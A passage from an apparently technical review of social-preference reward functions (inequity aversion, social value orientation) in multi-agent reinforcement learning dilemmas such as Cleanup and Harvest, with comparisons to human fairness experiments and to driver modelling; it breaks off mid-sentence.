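In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents did much better than groups of selfish ones. Two of the five consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group collected many apples. This worked only if enough of the group was guilty, because selfish agents could exploit the guilty ones. Envy didn't help. An envious agent can fine those who eat without cleaning, but the fine doesn't make cleaning itself more attractive.

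In Harvest, guilt brought only a small improvement even when all five agents had it. Hughes and colleagues suggest that guilt is a noisy signal in this game, since who is ahead depends on the exact arrangement of apples, which keeps changing. Envy worked much better, and a single envious agent was enough to make the group's harvest sustainable. That agent fined the others when they ate too fast, and they learned to hold back.

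The group ate many more apples, but the fines destroyed much of the benefit. Hughes and colleagues compare this to human experiments, in which punishment also uses up a lot of what cooperation produces. The parallel is rather loose, because the designers chose the size of the fine. Each unit spent on punishment takes 50 units from the target in Cleanup and Harvest, compared with three in Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter's 2002 experiment on altruistic punishment.

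This difference affects how envious an agent must be for punishment to be worthwhile. In the static two-person formula, someone who is behind and gives up 1 to reduce the other person's payoff by 3 narrows the gap by 2, which benefits them only if their alpha is above 0.5. Giving up 1 to reduce it by 50 narrows the gap by 49 if the other person is at least that far ahead, so an alpha slightly above 0.02 is enough. With the beam, almost any degree of envy makes it worthwhile to punish an agent with a large lead, so the Harvest result is weak evidence of how much envy a group needs when punishers must give up more to do the same harm.

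One hit also does more than restore equality, because the fine of 50 pushes the target's smoothed reward below zero. With a decay factor of 0.975, even an agent that ate an apple at every step could never have a smoothed reward above 40. The five selfish agents that Wang and colleagues trained collected about 400 apples per episode in Harvest between them, and eight hits would reduce the group's total reward by more than that.

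### Dictate, Give and Take

Hughes and colleagues also checked whether their agents behave like people in the dictator game. They built three small games with two agents in separate rooms, where the only way to affect the other agent is to press a button:

- In Dictate apples, the left agent starts with all the apples, and its button moves those it hasn't eaten to the other room.
- In Give apples, the left agent has twice as many apples as the right one, and its button creates extra apples for the right agent at no cost.
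- In Take apples, the left agent again has twice as many, and the right agent's button destroys whatever the left one hasn't eaten.

Selfish A3C agents had no reason to press any of the buttons and did not press them. Guilty agents pressed the button significantly more often in Dictate and Give, and envious agents did so in Take. Hughes and colleagues consider this consistent with evidence that most people give between 10% and 50%.

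Give and Take are easy tests because the agent can press the button without losing any reward. In the static formula, an agent that is ahead will give if its beta is above 0, and one that is behind will take if its alpha is above 0. Dictate is harder because the agent has to give up its own apples. The static formula predicts this only for a beta above 0.5, so an agent with a beta of 0.05 should keep everything.

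Hughes and colleagues don't report which beta they used in Dictate. If it was the 0.05 that worked best in their parameter search, smoothing could explain the giving, because the effective beta has to exceed 0.5. With a decay factor of 0.975, a beta of 0.017 would be enough. With the shorter memory that Demir and colleagues use, the agent would need a beta of 0.059, so 0.05 would again predict no giving. The result therefore shows that the new formula can produce generosity, but not that a person with the same beta would be generous. The test also measures only how often the agents press the button, so its results can't be compared with the range of human gifts.

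### Why the penalties help

Hughes and colleagues' main explanation is that inequity aversion, which they describe as an "early warning system", improves temporal credit assignment, the problem of learning which earlier actions caused a later outcome. An agent that strips a patch in Harvest gets its apples immediately, but the shortage comes hundreds of steps later and also depends on what everyone else did, so the connection is hard to learn by trial and error. Guilt penalizes the agent at the time of the selfish act. Envy works less directly, by giving other agents a reason to fine it at about that time.

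When the penalties were delayed to test this, guilt no longer helped in Cleanup and envy no longer helped in Harvest. This supports the idea that timing matters, though any training signal is harder to learn from when it arrives late.

The delay test also suggests that the benefit depends on a departure from the economic model. Fehr and Schmidt's formula compares final payoffs, so a faithful version would apply its penalty at the end of the episode, when it would be hardest to connect with any particular action. This would probably remove much of the benefit. Inequity aversion was meant to explain what people want, but in these agents it also helps training by providing an early signal of what their actions will lead to.

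The 2018 appendix backs up the explanation with a simple model of the short term. Cooperators get c and defectors get a larger amount d, however many agents cooperate. If a fraction p of a large group cooperates and a defector has a guilt weight of g, the defector's subjective payoff is

d − g · p · (d − c)

Hughes and colleagues argue that the defector's payoff falls below c for some values of p, so that cooperation can sustain itself, and they require only that g be positive. But the payoff falls below c only if g · p is greater than 1. Since p can't exceed 1, the guilt weight g must be above 1, which Fehr and Schmidt ruled out.

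In this model, a defector who switches to cooperation loses d − c and nobody else gains anything in the short term, which is like throwing away a dollar to reduce one's lead. The effective beta of 1.44 would be large enough to motivate the switch only if at least 70% of the group was already cooperating, whereas in Cleanup only two of five agents cleaned. The actual game is more favourable than the model because cleaning soon produces apples for others. An agent that cleans narrows the gap by both lowering its own reward and raising theirs, so a smaller guilt weight is enough.

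The explanation for envy instead assumes that envious agents mostly fine defectors. The formula doesn't distinguish a defector from an agent that is ahead for some other reason. The assumption holds in Harvest because the agents that eat too fast are usually ahead.

Hughes and colleagues also named three limitations. Guilty agents are easy to exploit, so nearly all agents have to be guilty for cooperation to last. The agents react to past outcomes, not predictions, which is a problem in games where luck plays a large role. And the designer has to choose the mix of guilty, envious and selfish agents, which is especially hard when the game treats agents differently.

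### Later tests

Wang and colleagues tested whether evolution could find a suitable social preference without anyone specifying it by hand. They replaced the fixed formula with a very small neural network that took everyone's smoothed rewards as input and produced the intrinsic reward. The network's weights evolved during training. When each agent had its own network and met random partners, the agents did no better than selfish ones in Cleanup, because selfish networks outcompeted the others. When all five players shared one network, and networks were selected by the group's total reward, the agents did as well as those with hand-written inequity aversion.

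The evolved preferences differed between the games. In Harvest, the network kept two large weights of opposite sign. In Cleanup, one of the two weights shrank to nearly zero, which Wang and colleagues interpret as agents simply finding it rewarding when others get rewards. If they are right, agents can cooperate in Cleanup just by valuing others' rewards, without disliking inequality.

In their 2026 experiments, Mohamed and colleagues compared the kinds of agent directly. They ran each kind eight times, in Cleanup with five agents and in a version of Harvest with seven. Unlike the original agents, these could see the whole map. The benevolent agents in the table gain whenever the others' average smoothed reward rises. The "look-ahead" agents are inequity-averse, but they estimate the others' rewards from their behaviour and also consider what each agent can expect to earn in future.

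| Agents | Cleanup: group total | Cleanup: poorest agent | Harvest: group total | Harvest: poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Inequity-averse, as in Hughes and colleagues | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Benevolent | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 1 |
| Inequity-averse with look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0 |

The Cleanup result held eight years later with a different algorithm, when inequity-averse agents earned almost four times as much as selfish ones. Benevolent agents earned even more, but their poorest member got nothing because some agents cleaned while others ate. So in Cleanup, inequity aversion matters more for how the group divides the apples than for how many it gets.

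Even so, the Hughes agents remained far from equal under a penalty weak enough for them to keep eating. The poorest agent earned half the group's average, and the two poorest did at least 71% of the cleaning.

Mohamed and colleagues think that smoothed rewards make cleaners seem worse off than they are, because an agent that has been cleaning looks far behind one that has just eaten, although its work will soon produce apples for it too. The look-ahead corrects for this, and in their Cleanup experiments it doubled the total reward of inequity-averse agents that estimated each other's rewards. Those agents shared both the apples and the cleaning almost equally. Mohamed and colleagues didn't test their explanation directly, and the correction is fragile. When agents could see only a 15 × 15 window, as in the original games, adding the look-ahead cut the Hughes agents' total from 573 apples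 to nothing. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2026) also describes the Hughes agents as backward-looking, and applies its own mix of altruism and fairness to expected future rewards.

The Harvest result did not replicate. Envy originally produced a sustainable harvest, but here it often led to a destructive exchange of fines. The average group total was −1,935, which means that the agents hit each other at least 38 times per episode on average, since each hit lowers the total by 51. The 95% interval runs from about −6,500 to +2,600, so the average is a poor guide to a typical run. Group size may be part of the problem, because agents in larger groups have more others to fall behind. With nine agents, the average dropped to −12,818. The algorithm, the agents' view and the parameters also differed from the 2018 experiments,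 so it isn't clear which change caused the collapse.

Demir and colleagues had more success with Harvest when all the agents were alike. They switched the algorithm to deep Q-learning and used a beam that removes its target from the game for 25 steps instead of fining it. In this version, inequity-averse agents outperformed selfish ones, which suggests that the 50-point fine isn't essential to the result.

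They then changed the value of the apples, so that five of the ten agents got 0.5 per apple and the other five got 1.5. Inequity aversion now worked badly. The low-reward agents fell behind even when they behaved just like the others, and the resulting penalty was so heavy that they stopped moving. The high-reward agents collected the remaining apples, which made the inequality worse. Demir and colleagues got both groups to cooperate by measuring each agent's smoothed reward against its own highest and lowest values so far. But they also adjusted the penalties for each type of agent and restricted what the agents knew about each other, so the rescaling may not fully explain the cooperation.

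## Social value orientation as a target ratio and as a weight

Researchers have turned social value orientation (SVO) into two different reward functions, whereas the inequity-averse agents in Cleanup and Harvest mostly use versions of one formula. Some researchers follow Griesinger and Livingston and use the SVO angle as a weight, which sets how much an agent values the others' reward relative to its own. Others use the angle to set a target ratio between the others' reward and the agent's own, which the agent tries to reach. Both groups call 45° "prosocial" and 90° "altruistic", although the two reward functions often favour opposite actions.

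### The target form

The target form comes from *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020), which draws on interdependence theory from social psychology. In this theory, people first transform a game's payoffs according to how they feel about the other players' outcomes, then act on the transformed payoffs.

To build this into an agent, McKee and colleagues defined the reward angle:

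θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

The angle is 45° when an agent gets exactly as much as the others' average, lower when it gets more and higher when it gets less. With θ* as the target angle, the agent learns from

Uᵢ = rᵢ − w · |θ* − θ|

where w sets how much a mismatch matters. The rewards inside the angle are smoothed running totals, as in the inequity-averse agents. The weight form has no target and no w:

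Uᵢ = cos(θ*) · rᵢ + sin(θ*) · average reward of the others

The table compares the two forms for a few outcomes with one other agent. It gives the utility for the weight agents (higher is better) and the gap between the target and the reward angle for the target agents (lower is better).

| Own reward, other's reward | 45° weight: utility | 45° target: gap | 90° weight: utility | 90° target: gap |
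|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 7.1 | 0° | 5 | 45° |
| 5, 9 | 9.9 | 15.9° | 9 | 29.1° |
| 1, 5 | 4.2 | 33.7° | 5 | 11.3° |
| 1, 1 | 1.4 | 0° | 1 | 45° |
| 100, 100 | 141.4 | 0° | 100 | 45° |

When its own reward is 5, a 45° weight agent prefers the other agent to get 9 rather than 5, because the total is larger, while a 45° target agent prefers the other to get 5. If the other already has 9, the target agent gains from destroying 4 of it, which makes it envious in the Fehr–Schmidt sense. It also shows guilt in that sense, because the gap is the same when it has 9 and the other has 5. McKee and colleagues compare their 45° agents to inequity-averse ones.

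An agent that uses a 90° orientation as a weight is indifferent between rewards of (5, 5) and (1, 5), with its own reward listed first, because it gives its own reward no weight. If it instead uses 90° as a target ratio, it gets closer to the target by lowering its own reward from 5 to 1, even though the other agent gains nothing. Fehr and Schmidt ruled out this kind of waste by capping beta below 1.

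The meaning of 0° also changes. An agent that uses the angle as a weight is selfish at 0°, but one that uses it as a target ratio reaches its target only if the others get nothing. With any positive w, the target agent therefore mildly prefers that the others have less, which psychologists would call competitive.

An agent with a 90° target still receives its extrinsic reward in full, so whether it gives up its own reward depends on w. McKee and colleagues set w to 0.1 in Cleanup. Suppose the angles are in radians and the discount and decay factors are those in Wang and colleagues' study. If an agent has eaten nothing and the others' smoothed rewards average 1, eating one apple drops its angle from 90° to 45°. The angle recovers only as the apple fades from the running total, and the discounted penalties add up to about 2.6, while the apple is worth 1. Eating the apple becomes worthwhile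 only once the others average about 70 apples per episode.

For an agent that already eats a lot, eating more barely increases the penalty. If its smoothed reward is 10 and the others' is still 1, one more apple changes its angle by about half a degree. The penalty also can't exceed w times 90°. An agent with a 90° target therefore has reason to eat either almost nothing or a great deal.

### Scale, zeros and negative rewards

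Because the angle depends only on a ratio, the intrinsic penalty is the same for rewards of (1, 1) and (100, 100). The second pair still gives the agent a higher total, but only because its own reward is larger. If everyone's rewards grow tenfold, the extrinsic part grows tenfold and the penalty stays the same, so fairness matters less as the group gets richer. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, both parts grow together. People's concern for fairness probably doesn't fade this way, since higher stakes changed offers only a little in the real-money experiments in Indonesia.

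When everyone's reward is zero, the ratio that determines the reward angle is undefined, and McKee and colleagues don't say what angle they use. The choice could matter a great deal in Cleanup, where each episode starts without apples and unsuccessful groups stay near zero throughout. Many programming languages have a two-argument arctangent that returns 0° in this case, so an agent with a 45° target would receive a penalty whenever the whole group had no reward. If the code instead adds the same tiny constant to both rewards in the ratio, the angle is 45° and the same agent would receive no penalty.

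Negative rewards, which occur because the agents can fine each other, cause a similar problem. As printed, the formula gives 45° for both (5, 5) and (−5, −5). If an agent's own reward falls from just above zero to just below it while the others' reward stays positive, the angle jumps from nearly 90° to nearly −90°. An arctangent that accounts for the signs of both rewards avoids the jump, but the paper doesn't specify one.

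### The case for a target

The target form captures prosocial people's concern for equality, which the weight form misses. In 1999 the psychologist Paul Van Lange argued that prosocials pursue equality as well as a high joint outcome. Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues (2018), in *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, accordingly define them as people who aim to equalise outcomes, maximise the joint outcome, or both. At 45°, the target form in effect rewards only equality, while the weight form rewards only the joint outcome.

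But the target form reserves equality for agents near 45°, and people with other orientations sometimes want it too. In the experiments in *Are prosocials unique in their egalitarianism?* (van den Bergh, Dewitte and de Cremer, 2006), individualists also demanded equal outcomes when their outcomes depended on each other. Van den Bergh and colleagues suggest that norms of fairness may override a person's SVO.

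An agent can also value equality without gaining from destruction. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* separates concern for others from concern for equality by giving each its own parameter. For two agents with positive rewards, the utility is

U = (a · ownᵖ + (1 − a) · otherᵖ)^(1/p)

Here a is the weight on the agent's own reward. At p = 1 the formula is a weighted sum, and lower p puts more emphasis on equality. With a at 0.5 and p at −1, the outcome (5, 5) is worth 5, (5, 9) is worth 6.4 and (7, 7) is worth 7. This agent would rather split 14 evenly than unevenly, but it never prefers the other agent to have less. That seems closer to Van Lange's description than either SVO formula. In Cleanup and Harvest, agents with this utility collected more than selfish and inequity-averse learners and shared it more equally.

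### Uniform and mixed populations

McKee and colleagues mainly studied whether groups do better when their members have different preferences. They trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which the apples grow in separate patches.

In the uniform populations, all 30 agents had the same target of 0°, 45° or 90°. In the mixed ones, the targets came from a bell curve with a mean between 15° and 75° and a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°. Each game had four uniform populations per target and 16 mixed ones per mean. The equality score ranges from 0, when one agent gets everything, to 1, when all agents earn the same.

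| Population | HarvestPatch: return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 15° | 553.4 | 0.90 | −0.1 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, mean 30° | 658.7 | 0.94 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
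| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,167.9 | 0.76 | 1,938.5 | 0.87 |

The returns appear to be totals for all 30 agents, because only that reading fits the median returns that McKee and colleagues report. If so, the best result in Cleanup is about 65 apples per agent per episode.

The all-altruist populations earned a lot but were very unequal. Their equality score was 0.29, the same as if 29% of the agents had split all the reward evenly and the rest had got nothing. McKee and colleagues explain that most agents worked for the group or held back, which satisfied their preference for selfless outcomes, while a few specialised in taking the reward that the others gave up.

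Some agents in such a group will inevitably miss their targets. The agent with the highest reward has at least as much as the others' average, so when rewards are positive its angle is at most 45°. The shape of the penalty probably deepens the split, since each further apple adds very little to the penalty of an agent that has already missed its target.

The mixed populations with a mean of 75° were much more equal than the altruists, and in Cleanup they also earned over three times as much. McKee and colleagues attribute this to diversity. Across all conditions, the median return in HarvestPatch was 27.8 for mixed populations and 15.8 for uniform ones. In Cleanup, it was 14.4 for mixed populations and 4.2 for uniform ones.

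The experiments don't cleanly separate the effect of diversity from that of the average target, because there was no uniform population at 75°. A 75° agent meets its target when the others average 3.7 times its own reward, so it can keep eating, whereas a 90° agent can meet its target only by eating nothing. That difference alone could explain much of the result. At 45°, the only mean used in both designs, diversity made little difference. Both kinds of population failed in Cleanup, and the mixed ones earned about 15% more in HarvestPatch, well within the spread between runs. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets seemed to help somewhat in HarvestPatch when the mean was high, but had no clear effect in Cleanup.

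The targets did affect individual agents' behavior. McKee and colleagues examined one successful population per game, each with a mean target of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets more often spared the last apple in a patch and kept further away from the others, which spread the harvest over more patches. In Cleanup, agents with higher targets removed more waste and went to the river while more apples were still in view. In both games, the angles that agents achieved were lower than their targets.

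### Prosocial agents and prosocial people

The most surprising result in the table is that uniform 45° populations, whose agents McKee and colleagues call prosocial, earned almost nothing in Cleanup.

Prosocial people cooperate more than others. In *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Balliet, Parks and Joireman (2009) combined 82 studies and found a correlation of 0.30 between SVO and cooperation. The correlation was 0.39 when participants played for imaginary stakes and 0.23 when they were paid. It was 0.29 in games about giving to a common pool and 0.22 in games about taking from one. Pletzer and colleagues later found almost the same overall correlation, 0.317, in 39 studies with 5,521 participants.

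A correlation of 0.30 explains only 9% of the variance, so we should not expect every group of prosocial people to solve every dilemma. But Cleanup resembles a giving game, where the correlation in humans is slightly stronger, and raising the target in Cleanup from 0° to 45°, the range in which most people score, made practically no difference. The populations that succeeded in Cleanup had average targets of 60° or more, and even a perfect altruist scores only 61.39° on the slider.

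However, the table compares whole populations rather than individuals, as the human studies do. The closer parallel is McKee and colleagues' finding that agents with higher targets cleaned more than others in the same population. So the human pattern reappears among the agents, but in a population with an average target of 75°, far above the usual human range.

The target form probably contributes to the failure at 45°. An agent that cleans while others eat falls behind them, so its angle rises above 45° and it is penalised. In Hughes and colleagues' experiments, guilt made agents clean but envy didn't, and a 45° target combines the two. An agent with a target of 75° isn't penalised for falling behind until the others are far ahead. w may also have been wrong for these agents, because McKee and colleagues chose it by testing all-altruist populations.

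People also start the game with expectations about what others will do. Pletzer and colleagues found that prosocials expect more cooperation from others than individualists and competitors do, and that this accounts for almost 40% of the link between SVO and cooperation. Expectations had a correlation of 0.63 with cooperation, much stronger than that of SVO. Participants whom the SVO measures classed as selfish also cooperated more when they expected their partner to. Neither SVO formula gives an agent such expectations. The agents in Cleanup start with random behaviour, and a 45° agent that tries cleaning early in training mostly learns that the others don't clean.

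### The weight form and diverse partners

Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, also wanted agents with different preferences, this time as training partners. They use the term "SVO target angle", but their formula is the weight form, with no smoothing, even though at least five of them had worked on earlier SVO or inequity-aversion agents. A reader who relied on the terminology would think the 2020 and 2023 agents had the same preferences.

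In most of their games, two players walk around a map collecting green (cooperative) and red (defecting) resources. When one hits the other with a beam, the resources they carry determine how each plays a round of the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt. In Chicken, the worst outcome is for both to defect. In Stag Hunt, players do best if both cooperate, but defecting is safer.

Madhushani and colleagues trained four agents in each game, with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°. The four agents carried clearly different mixes of resources in all three games, whereas agents trained without an intrinsic reward carried similar mixes. The method also worked in a five-player game about mushrooms, some of which feed only the eater and some only the other players. Agents with high angles ate more of the mushrooms that benefit others. Those with low or negative angles ate the mushrooms that feed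 only the eater, and even a kind that slightly lowers the eater's reward and destroys the others' food.

The angle means something different in a five-player game than in a two-player one, because the weight applies to the average of the others' rewards. An agent at 45° gives each of the four others' rewards a quarter of the weight it gives its own, and it would need an angle of 76° to maximise the group's total. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) avoids this confusion by using a share instead of an angle. Each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and splits the rest equally among the others, so with n players, every agent maximises the total at s = 1/n. The paper then describes a game by the largest s at which all agents still prefer to cooperate.

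A selfish agent then trained against the varied partners and was tested with partners it had not encountered in training. The table compares its score with that of an agent trained against selfish partners. Scores are scaled so that the best agent in each test gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

| Game | Trained with varied SVO partners | Trained with selfish partners |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 |
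| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 |
| Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 |

These differences are too small to show much with only three training runs each. The behaviour is more informative. In Stag hunt, the agent trained with varied partners learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In Chicken, it learned to defect against cooperators and cooperate with defectors, which is the best reply in that game. In the prisoner's dilemma, it always defected, because each of its SVO partners either always cooperated or always defected, so it had no reason to cooperate.

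The partners' rigidity follows from the weight form. In this prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. In a single round against a cooperator, an agent does better by cooperating if 3 cos θ + 3 sin θ is greater than 5 cos θ, which requires an angle above 34°. Against a defector, it does better by cooperating if 5 sin θ is greater than cos θ + sin θ, which requires only an angle above 14°. An agent above 34° therefore cooperates with everyone, one below 14° cooperates with no one, and one in between cooperates only with defectors.

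So no angle makes a weight agent cooperate only with cooperators, although people commonly lean that way. The Fehr–Schmidt formula produces this pattern for any beta above 0.4, because the guilt of defecting against a cooperator then outweighs the gain, while cooperating with a defector leaves the person poorer and envious. A 45° target agent also behaves this way if w is above about 2.5, with angles in radians. This is perhaps the best argument for the target form, but McKee and colleagues used a w of at most 0.2.

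Strong altruism can also reduce the harvest. *SocialJax* (2025), a collection of social dilemmas for testing learning agents, reports that SVO agents in its three Harvest games sometimes become less efficient at collecting apples and, in extreme cases, collect none. Its measure of cooperation still stays high, because the apples are still there.

### Estimating a driver's SVO

Driving researchers mostly use the weight form to predict what people will do. In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) wanted self-driving cars to recognise whether another driver is likely to give way. Without this ability, a car trying to turn left through heavy traffic may wait indefinitely for a gap.

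Their method treats driving as a game in which each driver maximises the weight-form utility, with φ as the SVO angle. The rewards cover things like progress, comfort and distance from other cars, and Schwarting and colleagues learned them from recordings of human drivers on US Highway 101. The system then estimates φ as follows:

1. It takes a range of candidate angles for the other driver.
2. For each one, it computes the path that the driver would take if all the cars responded optimally to each other.
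3. It compares these paths with the path that the driver actually takes.
4. It gives more weight to angles whose paths fit better, and updates the estimate as the cars move.

Schwarting and colleagues tested this on 92 highway merges. The table gives the squared error in predicted position relative to a baseline model in which other cars keep to their lanes.

| Model of the other driver | Relative error |
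|---|---|
| Keeps to the lane, no interaction | 1.000 |
| Interacts, purely selfish | 0.947 |
| Interacts, best fixed SVO for each merge | 0.821 |
| Interacts, SVO estimated continuously | 0.753 |

The paper's headline 25% reduction in error includes the gain from modelling interaction at all. Compared with a model of selfish drivers who interact, the continuous estimate reduces error by about 20%. This is a real improvement from a single number, but it doesn't show that the number measures concern for others, because the comparison includes no model with a different adjustable trait, such as how much of a hurry the driver is in.

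The estimate can change during a single merge, which is a reason for doubt. In one merge the paper describes in detail, the driver in the target lane seems selfish at first and doesn't leave a big enough gap. Three seconds later the driver drops back, and the estimate becomes more prosocial. Once the other car has merged, the driver closes the gap and the estimate returns to selfish. Predictions were better when the estimate could shift like this than with even the best fixed angle for each merge.

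Psychologists, however, treat SVO as a fairly stable part of personality, and people's slider scores change little over a week. A trait that stable can't rise and fall within a few seconds, so the estimate must also reflect something else. The driver may have noticed the other car late, or may follow a rule such as letting one car in. The reward function may also have set the wrong penalty for slowing down at that moment. Any of these would appear as a change in φ, because φ is the only parameter the model can adjust.

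Part of the movement may be estimation error. Schwarting and colleagues ran a simulation in which the other driver's true angle was a constant 80°. The estimate was accurate only while the two cars strongly affected each other; it was imprecise before the merge and drifted away from the true value afterwards. The apparent return to selfishness in the real merge could therefore have appeared only because the drivers had stopped interacting.

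The same caution applies to their finding that merging drivers are more competitive than the drivers around them. The difference is statistically significant, but the same person can merge at the start of a trip and let others merge a few minutes later. The finding probably reflects the situation of a driver whose lane is ending more than the kind of people who merge. Schwarting and colleagues seem to accept using the term SVO for something that changes with the situation when they discuss the self-driving car, since they suggest its SVO could become more competitive during a merge.

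More recent driving papers give SVO different meanings. *SocialTraj* (2025), a system that predicts vehicle paths, assumes that a driver's SVO stays consistent over short periods. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026), which covers encounters between pedestrians and vehicles, instead calculates an angle at every time step from the current rewards to oneself and to the other. Both rewards are always positive, so the angle stays between 0° and 90° and cannot represent a competitive preference. This angle describes how the encounter is going, so it can change while both parties' preferences stay the same.

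*SocialDriveGen* (2025), which generates traffic scenarios for testing, replaces the single angle with two separate scales so that it can represent a reckless driver, who cares little about themselves or others. The weight form can't do this because the squares of its two weights always add up to 1, so a low weight on others forces a high weight on oneself, which describes a selfish driver. The paper also notes that drivers usually can't tell where another driver wants to go, so they can realistically take into account only that driver's safety and comfort.

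## Intentions: why people reject the same offer at different rates

The Fehr–Schmidt model and both SVO formulas depend only on payoffs, so a person choosing between the same payoffs should decide the same way, whatever led up to the choice. Economists can test this directly, and people often decide differently. The experiments below give some idea of how much a reward function based on either model leaves out.

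### One offer, four alternatives

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, used an ultimatum game in which the proposer has only two options. One is always 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder (8/2), and the other differs between four versions of the game. Forty-five pairs played all four versions. Responders stated in advance how they would answer each offer, so there are 45 answers to every offer, including those nobody made. Cox, Friedman and Gjerstad (2005) reprint the counts in *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness*.

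| Alternative to 8/2 | Proposers who chose 8/2 | Responders who rejected 8/2 | Responders who rejected the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 14 | 20 (44%) | 0 |
| 2/8 | 33 | 12 (27%) | 1 |
| 8/2 (no real choice) | – | 8 (18%) | 8 |
| 10/0 | 45 | 4 (9%) | 40 |

In the Fehr–Schmidt model, accepting 8/2 gives the responder a utility of 2 − 6α and rejecting it gives 0. The responder therefore rejects if α is above 1/3, the general acceptance threshold for a 20% share. This calculation doesn't include the option the proposer turned down, so the model predicts the same rejection rate in all four games, whatever mix of α values the 45 responders had.

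Giving each person their own alpha doesn't explain the different rejection rates, because the same people answered in every game. At least 16 of them must have rejected 8/2 when the alternative was 5/5 and accepted it when the alternative was 10/0. SVO has the same problem. An agent that uses the SVO angle θ as a weight rejects 8/2 if 2 cos θ + 8 sin θ is negative, which requires an angle below about −14°. This cut-off is the same in all four games.

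The responders' behaviour also affects what a purely selfish proposer should do. With 5/5 available, a proposer who chose 8/2 could expect 8 × 25/45, or about 4.4, which is less than the 5 from sharing equally. If only 18% had rejected 8/2, choosing it would have been worth about 6.6. So responders who care about alternatives can make equal sharing the more profitable choice, even when it would not be if they judged outcomes alone.

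A distributional model can explain only the 18% who rejected the offer when the proposer had no choice. That proposer can't have meant anything by the offer, so these eight responders presumably objected to the division itself. Rejections fell to 9% when the alternative was 10/0, perhaps because some of them gave the proposer credit for avoiding something worse, but the difference is only four people.

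### Dice instead of a decision

A proposer can also lack control over the outcome. *Testing Theories of Fairness* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2000) studied this with a game in which players A and B each start with 12 points. A can take up to 6 points from B or give B up to 6, and the experimenter triples any gift. B can then give A points one for one, or give up 1 point to destroy 3 of A's.

In one treatment, A chose the first move. In the other, the experimenter rolled dice in front of B to determine A's move. The odds of each move matched how often people had chosen it in an earlier experiment, so B had no reason to resent the dice for being harsher than a human player.

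| | A chose the move (33 Bs) | Dice chose the move (23 Bs) |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of B's response on A after A took 6 | −8.09 | −1.43 |
| Average effect of B's response on A after A gave 6 | +6.55 | +1.39 |
| Bs who never rewarded or punished | 0% | 30% |

After A takes 6, A has 18 points and B has 6. Each point B spends on punishment removes 3 of A's, so a Fehr–Schmidt player with an alpha above 0.5 would spend all 6 and leave both players with nothing. About a quarter of the Bs did this when A had chosen to take the points. When a dice roll had determined A's move, at most about a quarter punished at all.

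Over the whole range of moves, each extra point that A gave raised B's response by about 1.2 points when A chose the move and by 0.3 when dice determined it. Roughly a quarter of the response remained when A did not choose the move, although the evidence that this remainder differs from zero is fairly weak.

Offerman (1999), in *Hurting hurts more than Helping helps*, found a similar contrast for harm. His responders could give up 1 unit to raise or lower the first mover's payoff by 4. Fehr and Charness report that, in the 2002 version, 83.3% retaliated against a deliberate harm and 16.7% against one caused by a random device. These percentages correspond to 10 and 2 people out of 12, so the exact rates are very uncertain, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. For help, the rates were 75% and 50%, and this gap could easily be due to chance.

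Offerman also asked subjects about their emotions, which is useful because most experimenters assume that subjects see an act as kind or unkind. Deliberate harm produced much stronger negative feelings than accidental harm, while deliberate and accidental help produced about the same positive feelings. However, his random device didn't choose between help and harm with the same probabilities as people, so responders may have reacted partly to the device.

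Intentions may matter less outside experiments like these. In a study described by Fehr and Charness, Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest had a representative Dutch sample respond to deliberate and random ultimatum offers, and concluded that inequity aversion tended to matter more than perceived intentions. Anthropologists have found that people in many non-Western societies put less weight on intent when they judge a harmful act. The Fehr–Schmidt model is therefore a decent first approximation, but it seems to miss more than half of the rejections in the game where the proposer could have shared equally.

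### Putting beliefs about kindness into the formula

In 1993 the economist Matthew Rabin proposed a utility function that rewards people for repaying kindness with kindness and harm with harm. In the form that Fehr and Charness use, with ρ for the weight on reciprocity, it is:

Uᵢ = πᵢ + ρ · f̃ⱼ · fᵢ

Here πᵢ is player i's own money, fᵢ is how kind i is to player j, and f̃ⱼ is how kind i believes j is being. When both kindness terms are negative, their product is positive, so hurting someone who has been unkind raises utility. Rabin's model covers only two players who move at the same time. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004) extended it to more players and to games in which players take turns.

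A simple way to measure kindness is to take what a player gives the other and subtract the average of the most and the least they could have given. Suppose the proposer offers 8/2 when 5/5 is available, and the responder thinks the proposer expected either offer to succeed. The proposer could have given 5 or 2, an average of 3.5, so the kindness of offering 2 is −1.5. The responder in turn can leave the proposer with 8 or 0, so accepting has a kindness of 4 and rejecting has −4. The utilities are then:

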